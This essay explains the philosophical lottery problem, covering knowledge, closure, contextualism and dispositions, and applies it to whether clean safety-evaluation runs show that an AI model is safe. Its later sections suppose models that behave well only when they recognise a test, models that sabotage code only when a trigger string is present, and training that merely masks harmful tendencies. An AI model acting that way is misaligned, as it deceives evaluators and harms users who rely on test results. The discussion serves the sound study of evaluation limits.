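# Lottery propositions and whether test results can give knowledge that an AI model is safe

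## The lottery problem

The lottery problem is a puzzle in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Some beliefs are almost certain to be true but do not seem to be knowledge, even when they are true. The standard example is the belief that a ticket in a large, fair lottery has lost. The puzzle applies to any field where people draw conclusions about one case from figures about many, including the safety testing of artificial intelligence (AI).

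Suppose you hold one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets. The organisers have drawn the winning number but have not announced it. On your evidence, the probability that your ticket lost is 99.9999%. You believe, based only on the odds, that it lost, and you are right. Most philosophers who discuss the case think you do not know that it lost. Smith shares this intuition in *Between Probability and Certainty*, a book about what justifies belief, but points out that it is strange, because it is hard to see how much more support a belief could have.

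DeRose (1996), in *Knowledge, Assertion, and Lotteries*, compares the belief that a lottery ticket has lost with a belief based on a newspaper. Suppose you read in the morning newspaper, which prints only the scores, that the Chicago Bulls beat the New York Knicks at basketball last night. DeRose's own newspaper had several times swapped the two teams' points, and such a mistake seems much more likely than a win in a huge lottery. Still, if someone asks who won, you answer "the Bulls", without a "probably", and almost anyone would say that you know. People count the belief about the game as knowledge, but not the belief that the ticket lost, even though the belief about the game is more likely to be wrong.

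DeRose rejects several obvious explanations. The openness of the future can't be the reason, because the draw is over. Nor does every chance of error rule out knowledge. Once you have heard the winning number on the radio and compared it with your ticket, you seem to know that you lost, although announcers also make mistakes. An explanation that is harder to dismiss is that somebody has to win the lottery, whereas nobody supposes that some copy of today's paper has the score wrong. DeRose gives a counterexample to each half of it. In the first, a billionaire hands numbered tickets to a million people and draws one number from a hundred million, so there is a 99% chance that nobody wins. The ticket holders still do not seem to know that they have lost. In the second, a newspaper adopts a printing process that makes its scores more reliable overall but reverses every result in one copy of each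 edition of over a million. Readers who know about this would still say flatly that the Bulls won, but they would hesitate to claim they know their own copy is not the bad one.

The ticket holder has only statistical evidence, which supports a claim about a case only through frequencies or odds in a class to which the case belongs. Smith adapts an example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. Joe was one of 100 people in the audience at a concert, and only one of them bought a ticket. It is 99% probable that Joe got in without paying, but few people would tell his employer that he did, and courts in many jurisdictions would not find against him on that figure. If a witness instead testified that she saw Joe climb the fence, people would act on her word and a court could too, even though witnesses lie and misperceive, and her testimony plausibly makes his guilt less than 99% likely. Turri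 (2016), in *Knowledge Attributions and Lottery Cases*, describes a similar contrast between "outside" information, which gives a base rate in a population, and "inside" information about the particular item. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a reader trusts a newspaper partly because of its record, but the printed score is linked to the particular game in a way that the odds are not linked to the particular ticket.

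### Hawthorne's puzzle

The lottery problem matters because it also affects everyday claims to knowledge, as Hawthorne (2004) showed in *Knowledge and Lotteries*. A person of modest means will say that she knows she cannot afford an African safari this year, and her friends will accept this. But if she cannot afford a safari this year, then she will not win a major lottery prize this year, and hardly anyone thinks she knows that before the draw.

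Two terms help here. An ordinary proposition is something people usually take themselves to know, such as the one about the safari. A lottery proposition is a highly probable proposition, such as "this ticket lost", that has only the odds to support it and that people do not ordinarily count as known. The puzzle is that the following claims cannot all be true:

1. People know many ordinary propositions, such as "I cannot afford a safari this year".
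2. They do not know the lottery propositions that these entail, such as "I will not win a major prize this year".
3. Knowledge is closed under deduction: competently deducing a conclusion from what you know gives you knowledge of it.

If the woman knows that she cannot afford the safari, she can deduce that she will not win the lottery, and by closure she knows it. *The Lottery Paradox* (Speaks 2008) lists the possible responses and finds none of them appealing. Denying that she knows she cannot afford the safari leads towards a broad scepticism, because almost every ordinary proposition entails some lottery proposition, as *Lotteries and Contexts* (Baumann 2004) observes. Granting that she knows she will not win contradicts the verdict that she does not know her ticket will lose. The remaining option is to reject closure.

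Under single-premise closure, if you know P, competently deduce Q from it and thereby come to believe Q, while keeping your knowledge of P throughout, then you know Q. This is the version that Alspector-Kelly, in *Epistemic Closure*, takes from Hawthorne. It requires competent deduction because knowing the axioms of geometry is not enough to know a theorem whose proof you have never seen. It requires the belief to come from that deduction because someone who believes Q out of wishful thinking does not know it merely because it follows from something she knows. Multi-premise closure extends the principle to a conclusion that follows from several known premises together.

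The philosopher Fred Dretske rejected even the single-premise version. In his example, a zoo visitor sees a striped animal in the zebra pen and knows that it is a zebra. It follows that the animal is not a cleverly disguised mule. But her evidence is how the animal looks, and a well-disguised mule would look the same. Dretske concluded that she knows it is a zebra but does not know that it is not a disguised mule. On this view, the woman of modest means can know that she will not be able to afford the safari without knowing that she will lose the lottery.

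She would then have to be ready to think "I know I can't afford a safari, but I don't know that I won't win the jackpot", which sounds absurd. There is also a logical problem, which Alspector-Kelly sets out for sceptical hypotheses and which applies equally here. Since "I cannot afford a safari" entails "I will not win", it is logically equivalent to "I cannot afford a safari and I will not win". Surely someone who knows a proposition can come to know an obvious equivalent of it, and someone who knows a conjunction can come to know either half. Together, these principles imply that if she knows she can't afford a safari, she can come to know she won't win. Dretske accepted both principles, so his theory as he wrote it is inconsistent, and a repaired version has to give up a principle that looks about as secure as any in epistemology.

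### Parked cars

More than a decade before Hawthorne's book, Vogel's *Are There Counterexamples to the Closure Principle?* extended the lottery puzzle to everyday knowledge. In his example, you parked your car a few hours ago on a side street in a big city, say on Avenue A, and you remember exactly where. You would say that you know where it is. If it is there, then nobody has stolen it and driven it away. But thieves take hundreds of cars every day in major U.S. cities, and many people feel that you do not know that yours is not one of them. Vogel compares parking in such a district to entering a lottery in which thieves pick cars more or less at random.

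Vogel finds three features that the lottery and car cases share. First, it would be unlikely but not abnormal for your ticket to win or your car to disappear. Second, you have some statistical reason, however slight, to think that it will happen. Third, you know, or are practically certain, that one of the tickets will win or that one of the cars like yours will disappear, so it would be arbitrary to believe that yours won't while refusing to believe the same of all the others.

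The problem extends beyond theft. Hawthorne thinks he knows that he will spend part of the summer in Syracuse, but not that he will escape the kind of fatal heart attack that strikes a few apparently healthy people every week. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that if quantum mechanics leaves a tiny chance that the chair in front of you is about to turn into a mere façade, that chance threatens even your knowledge that it will be a chair a moment from now.

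Vogel thinks some remote possibilities work differently. Nobody has reason to believe that some zoo somewhere keeps disguised mules, and it would be abnormal if one did. The disguised mule therefore lacks the features of a lottery outcome, and Vogel thinks the visitor knows from her background knowledge of how zoos operate that the animal is not a disguised mule. The car case is troublesome because you know that some cars are stolen and you cannot say why yours should be different.

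Vogel also defends closure in the car case itself. When someone mentions theft, people often withdraw their claim to know where the car is, as they should if closure holds. Vogel suggests a psychological explanation. Studies had found that people tend either to treat a very small chance as zero or to give it too much weight, and that they switch when something draws their attention to it. Contextualists instead explain the withdrawal by a shift in the meaning of "know". If Vogel is right, people may never grant that you know where the car is and, at the same time, deny that you know it hasn't been stolen. Vogel admits that the intuitions here are weak, and what people are willing to say cannot settle whether their judgment is correct before theft is mentioned or after.

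### Parity reasoning

Why do people refuse to count the belief about the ticket as knowledge? Hawthorne's answer is a line of thought called parity reasoning. Hill and Schechter, in *Hawthorne's Lottery Puzzle and the Nature of Belief*, lay it out with a lottery of 1,000 tickets, one of which must win:

1. Divide the possibilities into similar cases: ticket 1 wins, ticket 2 wins, and so on up to ticket 1,000.
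2. Compare your grounds for excluding each case. They are the same every time, namely odds of 999 in 1,000.
3. So if you can know that ticket 1 will lose, you can know the same of every other ticket that will in fact lose.
4. That is absurd. Therefore you do not know that ticket 1 will lose.

Suppose that ticket 1,000 will win. If you know of each of tickets 1 to 999 that it will lose, then by multi-premise closure you can know that all of them will lose. You also know that some ticket will win, so you could work out in advance that it will be ticket 1,000. This is absurd, because your only evidence is the odds, which are the same for every ticket.

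The reasoning applies even if no ticket wins. In the billionaire's draw, the possibilities can be divided by which number was drawn instead of by which ticket won. One of the hundred million numbers was drawn, the grounds for ruling out each number are the same, and your number is one of them.

Hawthorne offers parity reasoning partly as a description of how people think. Turri objects that nobody has shown that so elaborate a process takes place when someone says "you don't know that". The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is wrong. Hill and Schechter agree that parity reasoning may well explain why people disclaim knowledge of lottery propositions, but they hold that it is a fallacy because multi-premise closure is false.

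Their reason is that risks add up. Two propositions may each have a probability of 0.9 while their conjunction has a probability of only 0.8. In the thousand-ticket lottery, each of the 999 beliefs is 99.9% probable, but the probability that they are all true is one in a thousand, since they are all true only if ticket 1,000 wins. If a person can know something despite a small risk of error, then they may know each of many things without knowing the conjunction. Hill and Schechter think everyone is in this position. People know many things about arithmetic, their street and their own past, but they are aware that they occasionally make mistakes, so it would be arrogant for them to assert the conjunction of everything they know.

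Hill and Schechter also try to explain why multi-premise closure seems so obvious. They suggest that people test it on short arguments from very secure premises, where it does no harm. If two premises each have a probability of 0.98, for example, any conclusion they entail has a probability of at least 0.96. Hawthorne replies that if you know something, there is no chance that it is false, so there is no risk to add up. Hill and Schechter answer that this changes the meaning of "chance". In one sense, there is a chance of something whenever it is consistent with all that you know, and in that sense knowledge does exclude any chance of error. But the risk that adds up from premise to premise is a matter of ordinary probability, and they see nothing wrong with knowing something while giving its negation a probability slightly above zero.

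This seems enough to stop parity reasoning from being a proof. But as Alspector-Kelly points out, "I know P and I know Q, but I don't know that both are true" sounds as bad as anything a critic of single-premise closure has to say. A long chain of single-premise deductions can also accumulate risk if there is a small chance of a slip at every step, so it is not clear that one can drop the multi-premise principle and keep the single-premise one intact. Readers of DeRose's imaginary newspaper can divide up the copies of an edition exactly as ticket holders divide up the tickets. Doing so makes them doubt that they know their copy is a good one, but it hardly disturbs their confidence about the Bulls. Parity reasoning alone does not explain this difference, which is a difficulty for both sides.

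### Selling the ticket for a penny

Hawthorne also draws support from what people say and do. Before the draw, it is normally inappropriate to say outright that someone won't win. This would make sense if people should assert only what they know, a rule that Hawthorne and the philosopher Timothy Williamson both accept, and if they realise that they don't know the person will lose.

Hill and Schechter doubt the rule that people should assert only what they know. Nobody scolds a speaker for saying something false if she had good evidence for it, even though she didn't know it. Williamson answers that others excuse such speakers because the speakers reasonably believed that they knew. Hill and Schechter think it simpler to suppose that assertion requires only justified belief. They also doubt that people are reluctant to say that a lottery ticket will lose. Dan is working out whether he can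 afford a sailboat and wonders whether to allow for his lottery ticket. His friend Jerry can tell him to be serious, since they both know he isn't going to win, without sounding odd. It would be odd for Carol to tell Mary that Mary's ticket will lose while Mary is deciding whether to sell it, but Hill and Schechter put this down to relevance. Mary needs to hear about the small chance of winning, and Carol would mislead her by offering anything else as the most useful thing she has to say.

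Suppose someone offers Mary a penny for her lottery ticket. She reasons that the ticket is a loser, so she will get nothing if she keeps it, and she should therefore sell. This is plainly bad reasoning. Hawthorne argues that it is bad because she does not know that the ticket is a loser, and one may rely on a premise in practical reasoning only if one knows it.

Hill and Schechter reply that if Mary holds one of 10 million tickets and the prize is $5 million, her ticket is worth 50 cents on average, fifty times what the buyer is offering. Treating the chance of winning as zero is a simplification that saves effort and does no harm when it leaves the decision unchanged, as it does with Dan's sailboat, but it reverses the decision about Mary's ticket. People also take such possibilities into account even for things they think they know. Jill saw Jack in Providence this morning and claims to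 know that he is not in New York, but she would not stake her children's lives on it.

Hill and Schechter have the stronger argument here. Suppose you hold a betting slip that pays $5 million if the Knicks won, and you have just read that they lost to the Bulls. If papers get one score in 100,000 wrong, the slip is still worth about $50, and you would be foolish to sell it for a penny because the Bulls won. The penny inference is therefore just as bad when its premise is something almost everyone would say you know, so its badness cannot show that you don't know the lottery proposition. Some philosophers think knowledge depends on what is at stake, and they would say that the bet takes away your knowledge of the score. But then the penny example no longer shows a difference between lottery tickets and newspapers.

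### Two neighbouring problems

Strictly, the "lottery paradox" is an older problem about what it is rational to accept, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg published in 1961. Benton introduces it in *Lotteries and Prefaces* with coins and dice. You should not believe that a fair coin will not land heads. Benton then asks whether you should believe that two dice will not both land on six, which is about 97% likely, or that four dice will not all land on six, which is more than 99.9% likely. At some point most people say yes, apparently because they think a high enough probability makes a belief acceptable. But then it is acceptable to believe of each ticket in a thousand-ticket lottery that it will lose. If acceptable beliefs stay acceptable when combined, it is also acceptable to believe that every ticket will lose, even though you know that one will win.

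We can avoid Kyburg's paradox by dropping that last assumption and letting a rational person believe each of many things without believing them all together. Benton's other example, the preface paradox, makes this attractive. Someone who has written a long, careful book stands by each of its claims but still says in the preface that some of them are probably wrong. Dropping the assumption doesn't solve the problem about knowledge, though. That problem arises for one person with one ticket, and the step from the safari to the lottery uses a single premise, so it doesn't require combining beliefs.

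The lottery case also differs from Gettier cases, named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, in which a justified belief is true by luck and so falls short of knowledge. In Smith's version, you walk into a room and see a red wall. The wall is red, but a hidden lamp is flooding it with red light, and it would have looked the same to you if it had been white. Your belief was a good candidate for knowledge, and in a normal room it would have been knowledge. The belief about the lottery ticket was never a good candidate, because the fault lies in how you formed it. Nothing unusual is happening around the lottery, and changing the circumstances would not make the belief knowledge. You could also have noticed this fault before the draw, whereas nothing in the red room warns you about the lamp.

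### From tickets to AI models

An evaluation is a test that puts an AI model in chosen situations and scores what it does. Suppose an evaluator has run several thousand evaluations on one model, many of which gave it a chance to sabotage the code it was writing, and it never did anything dangerous. She wants to say that the model is safe, meaning that it has no dangerous disposition. A dangerous disposition is a standing tendency to act harmfully under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. "This model will not sabotage our code next month" sounds like an ordinary proposition that a company would like to take as known. It entails that the model is not one of those that pass every test and sabotage code the month after. Perhaps her only reason for believing this is that such models are rare. In that case she is in the same position as the lottery ticket holder, and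 more tests of the same sort may make it less likely that the model is dangerous without letting her know that it is safe. Or perhaps the test results are evidence about this particular model in the way that a score printed in a newspaper is evidence about last night's game. In that case she may know that the model is safe, even though tests, like newspapers, are sometimes wrong.

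## Whether lottery beliefs might be knowledge after all

The evaluator has a problem only if the ticket holder doesn't know that her ticket lost. If long odds can give knowledge, and models that pass every test and later sabotage code are very rare, then the evaluator may know that her model is not one of them. Philosophers have mostly relied on their own intuitions about the ticket. Hawthorne took it as given that people are inclined to deny knowledge in lottery cases, and cited the New York State lottery's slogan, "Hey, you never know".

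### What people say when asked

Turri and Friedman (2013), in *Winners and losers in the folk epistemology of lotteries*, asked people outside philosophy whether lottery beliefs are knowledge. In their first experiment, 45 people in the United States read about Lois, who turns down a lottery ticket at a shop because she doesn't want to buy a losing one. The ticket is in fact a loser. 9% said Lois knew it would lose, and the rest said she only believed it. But 80% said her belief was justified.

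A second experiment compared relying on the odds with relying on a news report. Each of 143 people read one of three stories about Ellen, who correctly concludes that her ticket lost. In one, she has seen the news and remembers that newscasters misreport the number one time in ten million, so her risk of error is the same as if she had relied on the odds.

| Ellen's reason for thinking her ticket lost | Said she knows | Said there was some chance it had won |
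|---|---|---|
| A ticket has a 1 in 10 million chance of winning | 20% | 88% |
| The news gave another number, with a 1 in 10 million chance of a misreport | 66% | 90% |
| The news gave another number (no odds mentioned) | 80% | 39% |

People were three times as likely to say that Ellen knew if she had seen the news, even though the risk of error was the same. So they don't deny knowledge merely because a belief could be wrong. Given the answers about Lois, their reason isn't that they think the belief is unreasonable, either.

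Longer odds may not make people more willing to say that someone knows his ticket has lost. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2017), in *Lottery judgments*, recruited 500 people for two surveys. The survey about knowledge, which had 168 usable participants, described Harry, who has a losing ticket and only the odds to go on. When his chance of winning was 1 in 10,000, 14% said he knew that he had lost. When it was 1 in 10<sup>80</sup>, 17% did, which is not a significant difference. Over the same range, the share who called his belief justified rose from 82% to 97%. The result about knowledge surprised Ebert and colleagues, because their own students had seemed to change their minds when the odds became extreme. They now think they had unintentionally influenced the students.

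The result counts against the idea that people call a belief knowledge once it is probable enough, because a belief with a 1 in 10<sup>80</sup> chance of being false would pass almost any threshold short of certainty. If the evaluator's evidence is like the ticket holder's, more of it may make people more willing to call her belief that the model is safe reasonable, but not more willing to say that she knows it.

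The same pattern appears outside lotteries. Friedman and Turri, in *Is Probabilistic Evidence a Source of Knowledge?*, gave 138 people a story about either a lottery ticket or a striped animal. In the lottery story, 11% said that the woman knew her ticket was a loser. In the other story, she saw a zebra at a zoo, and 78% said that she knew what it was, although her son had just suggested that it might be a painted mule. The zebra example is Dretske's, and most people seem to side with Vogel about it. In a closer comparison, 67 people read about Mary, who sees a dancing bear in the street and wonders whether it is a person in a suit. When she concluded that the bear was real by looking carefully, 74% said she knew, compared with 42% when she reached the same conclusion by considering the odds.

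Turri tested his distinction between outside and inside information on 209 people. Some read that Janice had found that 99% of all lottery tickets lose. Others read that her statistical analysis of her own ticket's numbers showed they were 99% likely to lose. Both groups put the probability at about 98%, but average agreement that Janice knew her ticket was a loser, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.2 with the general figure and 4.6 with the specific one. This supports the distinction, but it also makes the judgments look less trustworthy, because if the lottery is fair, Janice can't learn anything beyond the general odds by analyzing her numbers. People seem to have given her credit for evidence that only sounded as if it was about her ticket. A developer could get the same undeserved credit by presenting a base rate for models in general as a finding about its own model.

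Other results suggest that whether people say someone knows depends partly on the word "lottery". Turri and Friedman told 242 people about Abigail, who looks at the serial number on a ten-dollar bill and then hears odds about it from a statistician. When she concluded that the number would not win that week's lottery, 50% said she knew, compared with 63% when she concluded, at the same odds, that it was not Barack Obama's mobile phone number. Turri and Friedman suspect that "you never know" has become a stock response to lotteries. That can explain only part of the pattern, because the dancing bear case doesn't involve a lottery.

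It is also unclear how much a causal story makes people more willing to say that a ticket holder knows she has lost. Turri and Friedman told some participants that the mafia had rigged the lottery, leaving outsiders with a 1 in 10 million chance of winning, and 14% said that the ticket holder knew she had lost. In an ordinary lottery with the same odds, 27% said so, and the difference was not significant. Ebert and colleagues used a similar story and found a small rise, from 16% to 24%.

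These surveys show that philosophers described the common verdict correctly, but surveys can't establish that the verdict is right. Half of Abigail's readers rejected it.

### Why the sense of knowing comes and goes

Nagel (2018), in *The Psychological Dimension of the Lottery Paradox*, explains why people claim to know something and then withdraw the claim a moment later. Psychologists distinguish intuitive thinking, in which an answer comes to mind without conscious steps, from reflective thinking, in which a person keeps alternatives in mind and works through them. In 2018, if you asked someone who the pope was, "Francis" came to mind at once. Suppose you then pointed out that men of his age in his region died at a rate of 6.9% a year, so the chance that he had died in the past hour was about eight in a million. After hearing this, people feel less inclined to say that they know who the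 pope is.

Nagel thinks the quick answer assumes that you learned the fact from someone who knew it and that nothing relevant has changed since. The mortality figures make you question the second assumption, so you now need an argument that Francis did not die in the past hour. You don't have one, and you can't appeal to the fact that he is pope, because that is what is in doubt. Nagel suggests that you may still know that he is pope. On the theory of mind she favours, people work out what they know partly from their own inner speech, so they may mistake the lack of an argument for a lack of knowledge.

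Memory adds to the effect, because people remember the gist of a risk more easily than the figure, and so remember a tiny risk as no risk. Nagel cites a study in which people were told the risk of disabling injury from travelling without a seat belt. Of those told that it was 1 in 100,000 per trip, 10% said they would change their habits. Of those told the equivalent lifetime risk, about one in three, 39% said so. This fits Vogel's suggestion that people either ignore a small chance or give it too much weight. But the odds are part of the idea of a lottery ticket, so people think about tickets reflectively from the start.

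This account works better for the belief about the safari than for the belief about the ticket. It explains how a woman could still know that she can't afford a safari while feeling less sure of it. But she already had good support for that belief in what she knows about her income. The only support for the belief that the ticket will lose is the odds, and explaining why people doubt it does not show that they are wrong to doubt it.

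### One standard for everyone

Hawthorne compares four theories of what it means to say that someone knows something. Three are invariantist, which means that "know" has the same meaning whoever is speaking. On two of these, sceptical invariantism and simple moderate invariantism, what it takes to know something also doesn't depend on how much is at stake.

Sceptical invariantism sets the standard for knowledge so high that nobody knows lottery propositions or the ordinary propositions that entail them. The best argument for it is its consistency. It preserves closure, for one premise or many, and fits the thought that if million-to-one odds aren't good enough for knowledge, neither is a newspaper that sometimes prints the wrong score. Its main problem is that it implies people know almost nothing of what they claim to know. If they should also assert and act on only what they know, then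 nearly everything they say and do is improper. The sceptic must also hold that people constantly misapply the word "know". Of the 127 people in Turri's experiment who agreed that Janice knew the proposition in question, 122 also gave it a probability below 100%.

Simple moderate invariantism sets the standard low enough for ordinary knowledge, accepts single-premise closure and concludes that people often do know that their ticket will lose. Baumann (2020), in *DeRose on Lotteries*, gives two arguments that they can know this. The first changes the lottery step by step:

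1. Start with an ordinary lottery with a million tickets, in which yours loses.
2. Reverse the results, so that every ticket wins except one, and yours is among the winners.
3. Let winning mean staying alive and losing mean being shot.
4. Replace the draw with a revolver that has a million chambers and one bullet.
5. Replace the revolver with a medicine that kills one in a million of the people who take it.

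Baumann finds it very plausible that someone who takes the medicine, and will in fact be fine, knows that she will survive. None of the changes between the lottery case and this one seems to affect what a person can know. So the original ticket holder knows that she has lost.

In the second argument, Mr Havit owns 999,999 of the million tickets and Mr Nogot owns the other one. One of Havit's tickets will win. Baumann says that Havit can surely know in advance that he will win. Then Nogot can know it too, and can deduce that his own ticket will lose. But Nogot's evidence about his ticket would be the same if each of the other tickets had a different owner. So anyone with a losing ticket in an ordinary lottery can know that it will lose.

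The first argument also works in reverse. Someone who is sure that nobody knows the ticket will lose may conclude that the patient doesn't know she will survive either, and only seems to because people don't normally think of a prescription as a draw. The second argument is harder to resist. Given who owns the tickets, "Havit will win" and "Nogot will lose" are either both true or both false, yet many people would probably say that the first can be known and the second can't. At least one of those reactions must be mistaken, but the example doesn't show which.

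The main drawback of the simple view is how much it has to explain away. It needs Hill and Schechter's answer to the penny offer and, like their view, requires giving up multi-premise closure. It also implies that more than 80% of people are wrong about Harry, even at odds of 1 in 10<sup>80</sup>.

### Standards that move

Contextualists, including Stewart Cohen, DeRose and David Lewis, hold that the standard for "know" depends on the speaker's situation. The standard is low in casual conversation and rises once the speakers start discussing lottery wins or car thieves. The best argument for contextualism is that it explains why people withdraw their claims without implying that they were mistaken at either point. The woman speaks truly when she says she knows she can't afford a safari, and again when someone mentions the lottery and she says she doesn't know. Closure holds as long as the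 standard stays the same from premise to conclusion.

One problem for contextualism is that speakers don't seem to notice when the meaning of "know" changes. When people withdraw a claim to knowledge, they generally think the earlier claim was wrong, not that they were using the word differently. Hawthorne adds an argument about assertion. Suppose Bob, in a relaxed conversation, properly asserts something on good evidence. Sue is in a situation that calls for a strict standard, so she can truly say that Bob doesn't know it. But whether Bob spoke properly depends on his situation, not hers. Sue can therefore truly say that Bob properly asserted something he didn't know. This conflicts with the rule that people should assert only what they know, which DeRose had used to argue for contextualism.

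The zoo story also poses a problem for the simplest version of contextualism, which says that mentioning a possible error is enough to raise the standard for knowledge. The boy mentions that the animal could be a painted mule, and most people still say that his mother knows it is a zebra. A contextualist can answer that nobody took the boy seriously.

Hawthorne leans towards sensitive moderate invariantism. On this view, the standard for knowledge depends on the situation of the person whose knowledge is in question, whoever is talking about her. She can lose knowledge because the possibility of error is on her mind or because too much depends on her being right. Dan can know that his ticket will lose while he plans his budget for a sailboat, but Mary can't know that hers will lose while she is deciding whether to sell it for a penny. The best argument for the view is that it preserves the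 link between knowledge and action. In *Knowledge Central*, Turri, Friedman and Keefner give evidence that people make this link. They report five experiments with 1,710 participants. In the first three, people were more willing to say that someone should act when the story described her as knowing something than when it described her as believing it or being certain of it.

One problem with this view is that two people with the same evidence can differ in what they know. In an example of Stewart Cohen's, a passenger reads on his itinerary that his flight stops in Chicago. Two other travellers, who have far more at stake, read the same itinerary and decide that they need to check. If the itinerary isn't good enough evidence for them to know about the stop, it is hard to believe that it is good enough for him. The lottery itself is also a problem for the view. Most ticket holders have no decision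 to make about their tickets, so if they lack knowledge, it must be because they are thinking about the possibility of winning. On the version Hawthorne cautiously prefers, thinking about that possibility removes knowledge by weakening their belief that they will lose. But people who say that they don't know usually mean that their evidence is too weak, and on this version they would be right only by accident.

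### The hobbyist and the developer

Suppose a company publishes a clean run for a new AI model, meaning a series of evaluations in which the dangerous behaviour never appears. A hobbyist downloads the model to sort photographs on a laptop, while the company is about to release it to a billion people. Both have read the same results, and both correctly believe that the model has no dangerous disposition.

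According to contextualists, whether they know this depends on who is talking. The hobbyist's friends may truly say that both of them know, while an inspector at a public hearing may truly say that neither does. This could cause trouble in practice, because a manager might truly say over lunch, "We know it's safe", but an official who repeated the claim at the hearing would be saying something false. The two would not disagree, although everyone present would think they did.

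If whether someone knows something depends on what is at stake for them, the hobbyist may know that the model is safe while the company does not. This has some appeal, because we want the company to be more careful, but it has strange consequences. People can normally learn something from a person who knows it, yet the hobbyist could not give the company this knowledge by telling it that the model is safe. And if the company cancelled the release and used the model only to sort its own photographs, it could come to know that the model was safe without running another test.

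A better explanation is that the stakes change what the hobbyist and the company should do, but not what they know. Suppose that, given the clean run, there is still a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model is dangerous. If a dangerous model would cost the hobbyist $100, the expected loss is one cent, and another day of testing would waste time. If it would do $100 billion of damage after a worldwide release, the expected loss is $10 million, and a $1 million round of tests that would reliably expose the fault is well worth paying for. The probability is the same in both cases, and the difference in cost is enough to explain why only the company should keep testing.

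Baumann defends this separation between knowing something and being entitled to stop checking it. He imagines Fortunata, who reads in the paper that she has won the lottery. If she believes the report, she knows that she has won, but she should still check before she spends the money. He also cites Jessica Brown's example of a surgeon who knows which kidney to remove but should still look at the patient's notes before operating. It sounds quite natural to say that the surgeon knows and should check anyway. On Baumann's view, closing a question requires knowledge, but knowledge may not be enough.

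This reply requires giving up the rule that you may always act on what you know. Defenders of the stakes view will object that we say someone knows something largely to tell others that they can rely on her. But the surgeon's case already counts against the rule, and giving it up seems more acceptable than holding that a company can come to know a model is safe by cancelling its release. Without the rule, the clean run gives knowledge either to both the hobbyist and the company or to neither. The company may still have to go on testing even if both know that the model is safe, and the hobbyist can sort the photographs even if neither does.

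## What it means to say that a model lacks a dangerous disposition

When the evaluator says that her model has no dangerous disposition, her claim covers situations the model has never been in as well as those she has tested. Philosophers usually explain dispositions with the example of a glass, which is fragile even if nobody ever knocks it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing about an object's actual behaviour ever seems necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. Two objects can behave alike for as long as they exist and differ only in what they would have done in other circumstances. Likewise, two AI models with identical test records can differ in what they would do in situations nobody has tested.

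### Packed glasses and concrete blocks

A disposition has stimulus conditions, which trigger it, and a manifestation, which is what then happens. Roughly speaking, the stimulus for fragility is being struck and the manifestation is breaking. On the simplest theory, an object is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it.

A fragile glass in thick packing material is a problem for this theory, because the packing would stop the glass from breaking if someone struck it. Philosophers say that the packing masks the glass's fragility. A similar problem arises if a device makes a live wire dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire is live, but anyone who tested it by touch would find it dead. The theory can also count something as fragile when it isn't. In David Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but someone nearby who hates styrofoam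 will tear it apart if they hear anyone strike it.

Evidence about an AI model's behaviour can mislead us about its dispositions. A filter that blocks harmful outputs masks the model's tendency to produce them. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test is like a wire that goes dead only when an inspector touches it. A harmless model can seem to have sabotaged a program if someone else altered the file after the model worked on it.

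Some philosophers defend the simple theory by saying that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only when struck without its packing. For a model behind a filter, either description will do, provided people say whether they mean the model alone or the model with its filter. The case is harder when the mask is inside the object, and philosophers disagree about whether that is possible. Training that teaches a model to refuse requests it used to carry out may have removed the old tendency or only masked it. The difference matters to anyone who might retrain the model later, because a masked tendency can come back.

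Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argue that no single "would break if" statement can capture fragility. A sturdy concrete block that withstands heavy blows is not fragile, even if it would shatter when dropped on one particular corner at exactly the right angle and force. A crystal glass is fragile even if it would survive one precise kind of drop. Fragility also comes in degrees, whereas a "would break if" statement is simply true or false. Manley and Wasserman propose instead that an object is disposed to do something under a condition if it would do it in a suitable proportion of the specific cases in which the condition holds. What counts as suitable depends partly on the context.

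Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, adds the case of an object that has a 99% chance of breaking however anyone drops it. We can't say of any kind of drop that the object definitely would break, yet it is surely fragile. She suggests taking complete possible courses of events, including how each chance process turns out, and counting those in which the object breaks. This approach suits AI models, which usually choose their words partly at random and so can answer the same request harmlessly on one run and harmfully on the next. *Minkish dispositions* calls a disposition "minkish" when something has it but might not display it when triggered, and describes such cases as entirely familiar.

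The main difficulty with the proportion account is that nobody knows how to measure the proportion. There are infinitely many ways to drop a glass, and some should presumably count for more than others. Evaluators have the same difficulty when they decide which situations to test and how to average the results.

Cases like the concrete block matter more in AI. Suppose a model sabotages code only when a file contains one particular string of characters. Like the block, it may not count as having the disposition across coding tasks in general, because it sabotages code in only a tiny proportion of them. But it is strongly disposed to sabotage code when the file contains that string, and an attacker who knows the string can supply it. A claim that a model has no dangerous disposition must therefore cover narrow conditions as well as broad ones. The proportion of cases needed to count as a disposition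 is also lower for serious harms. A model that sabotaged one program in 1,000 would be dangerous, even though we wouldn't normally call a glass fragile if it broke in one drop out of 1,000.

### Capabilities and propensities

AI researchers usually say "propensity" where philosophers say "disposition", and contrast it with capability. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, explain that a model is capable of something if it would usually succeed when it tried, while its propensities are the ways it tends to behave. A model may know how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon and still refuse to do so. Developers have more practice at testing capabilities than propensities. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a model for writing code, gives results from three tests of biological knowledge but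 only one assessment of a propensity. That assessment, of the model's tendency towards dishonesty, is presented as an initial step.

Capability is a poor guide to propensity. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' general ability with how safely they behaved and found a correlation of only about 0.10. A propensity can also appear under some conditions and not others. In *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), three models wrote 300 answers to ordinary storytelling and problem-solving tasks, and no answer resolved a problem by divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or anything similar. When the researchers asked for such solutions, the models supplied them 80% to 87% of the time. The behaviour is harmless, but the result shows that models can give no sign of a behaviour in 300 tests under one condition and still have a strong tendency towards it under another.

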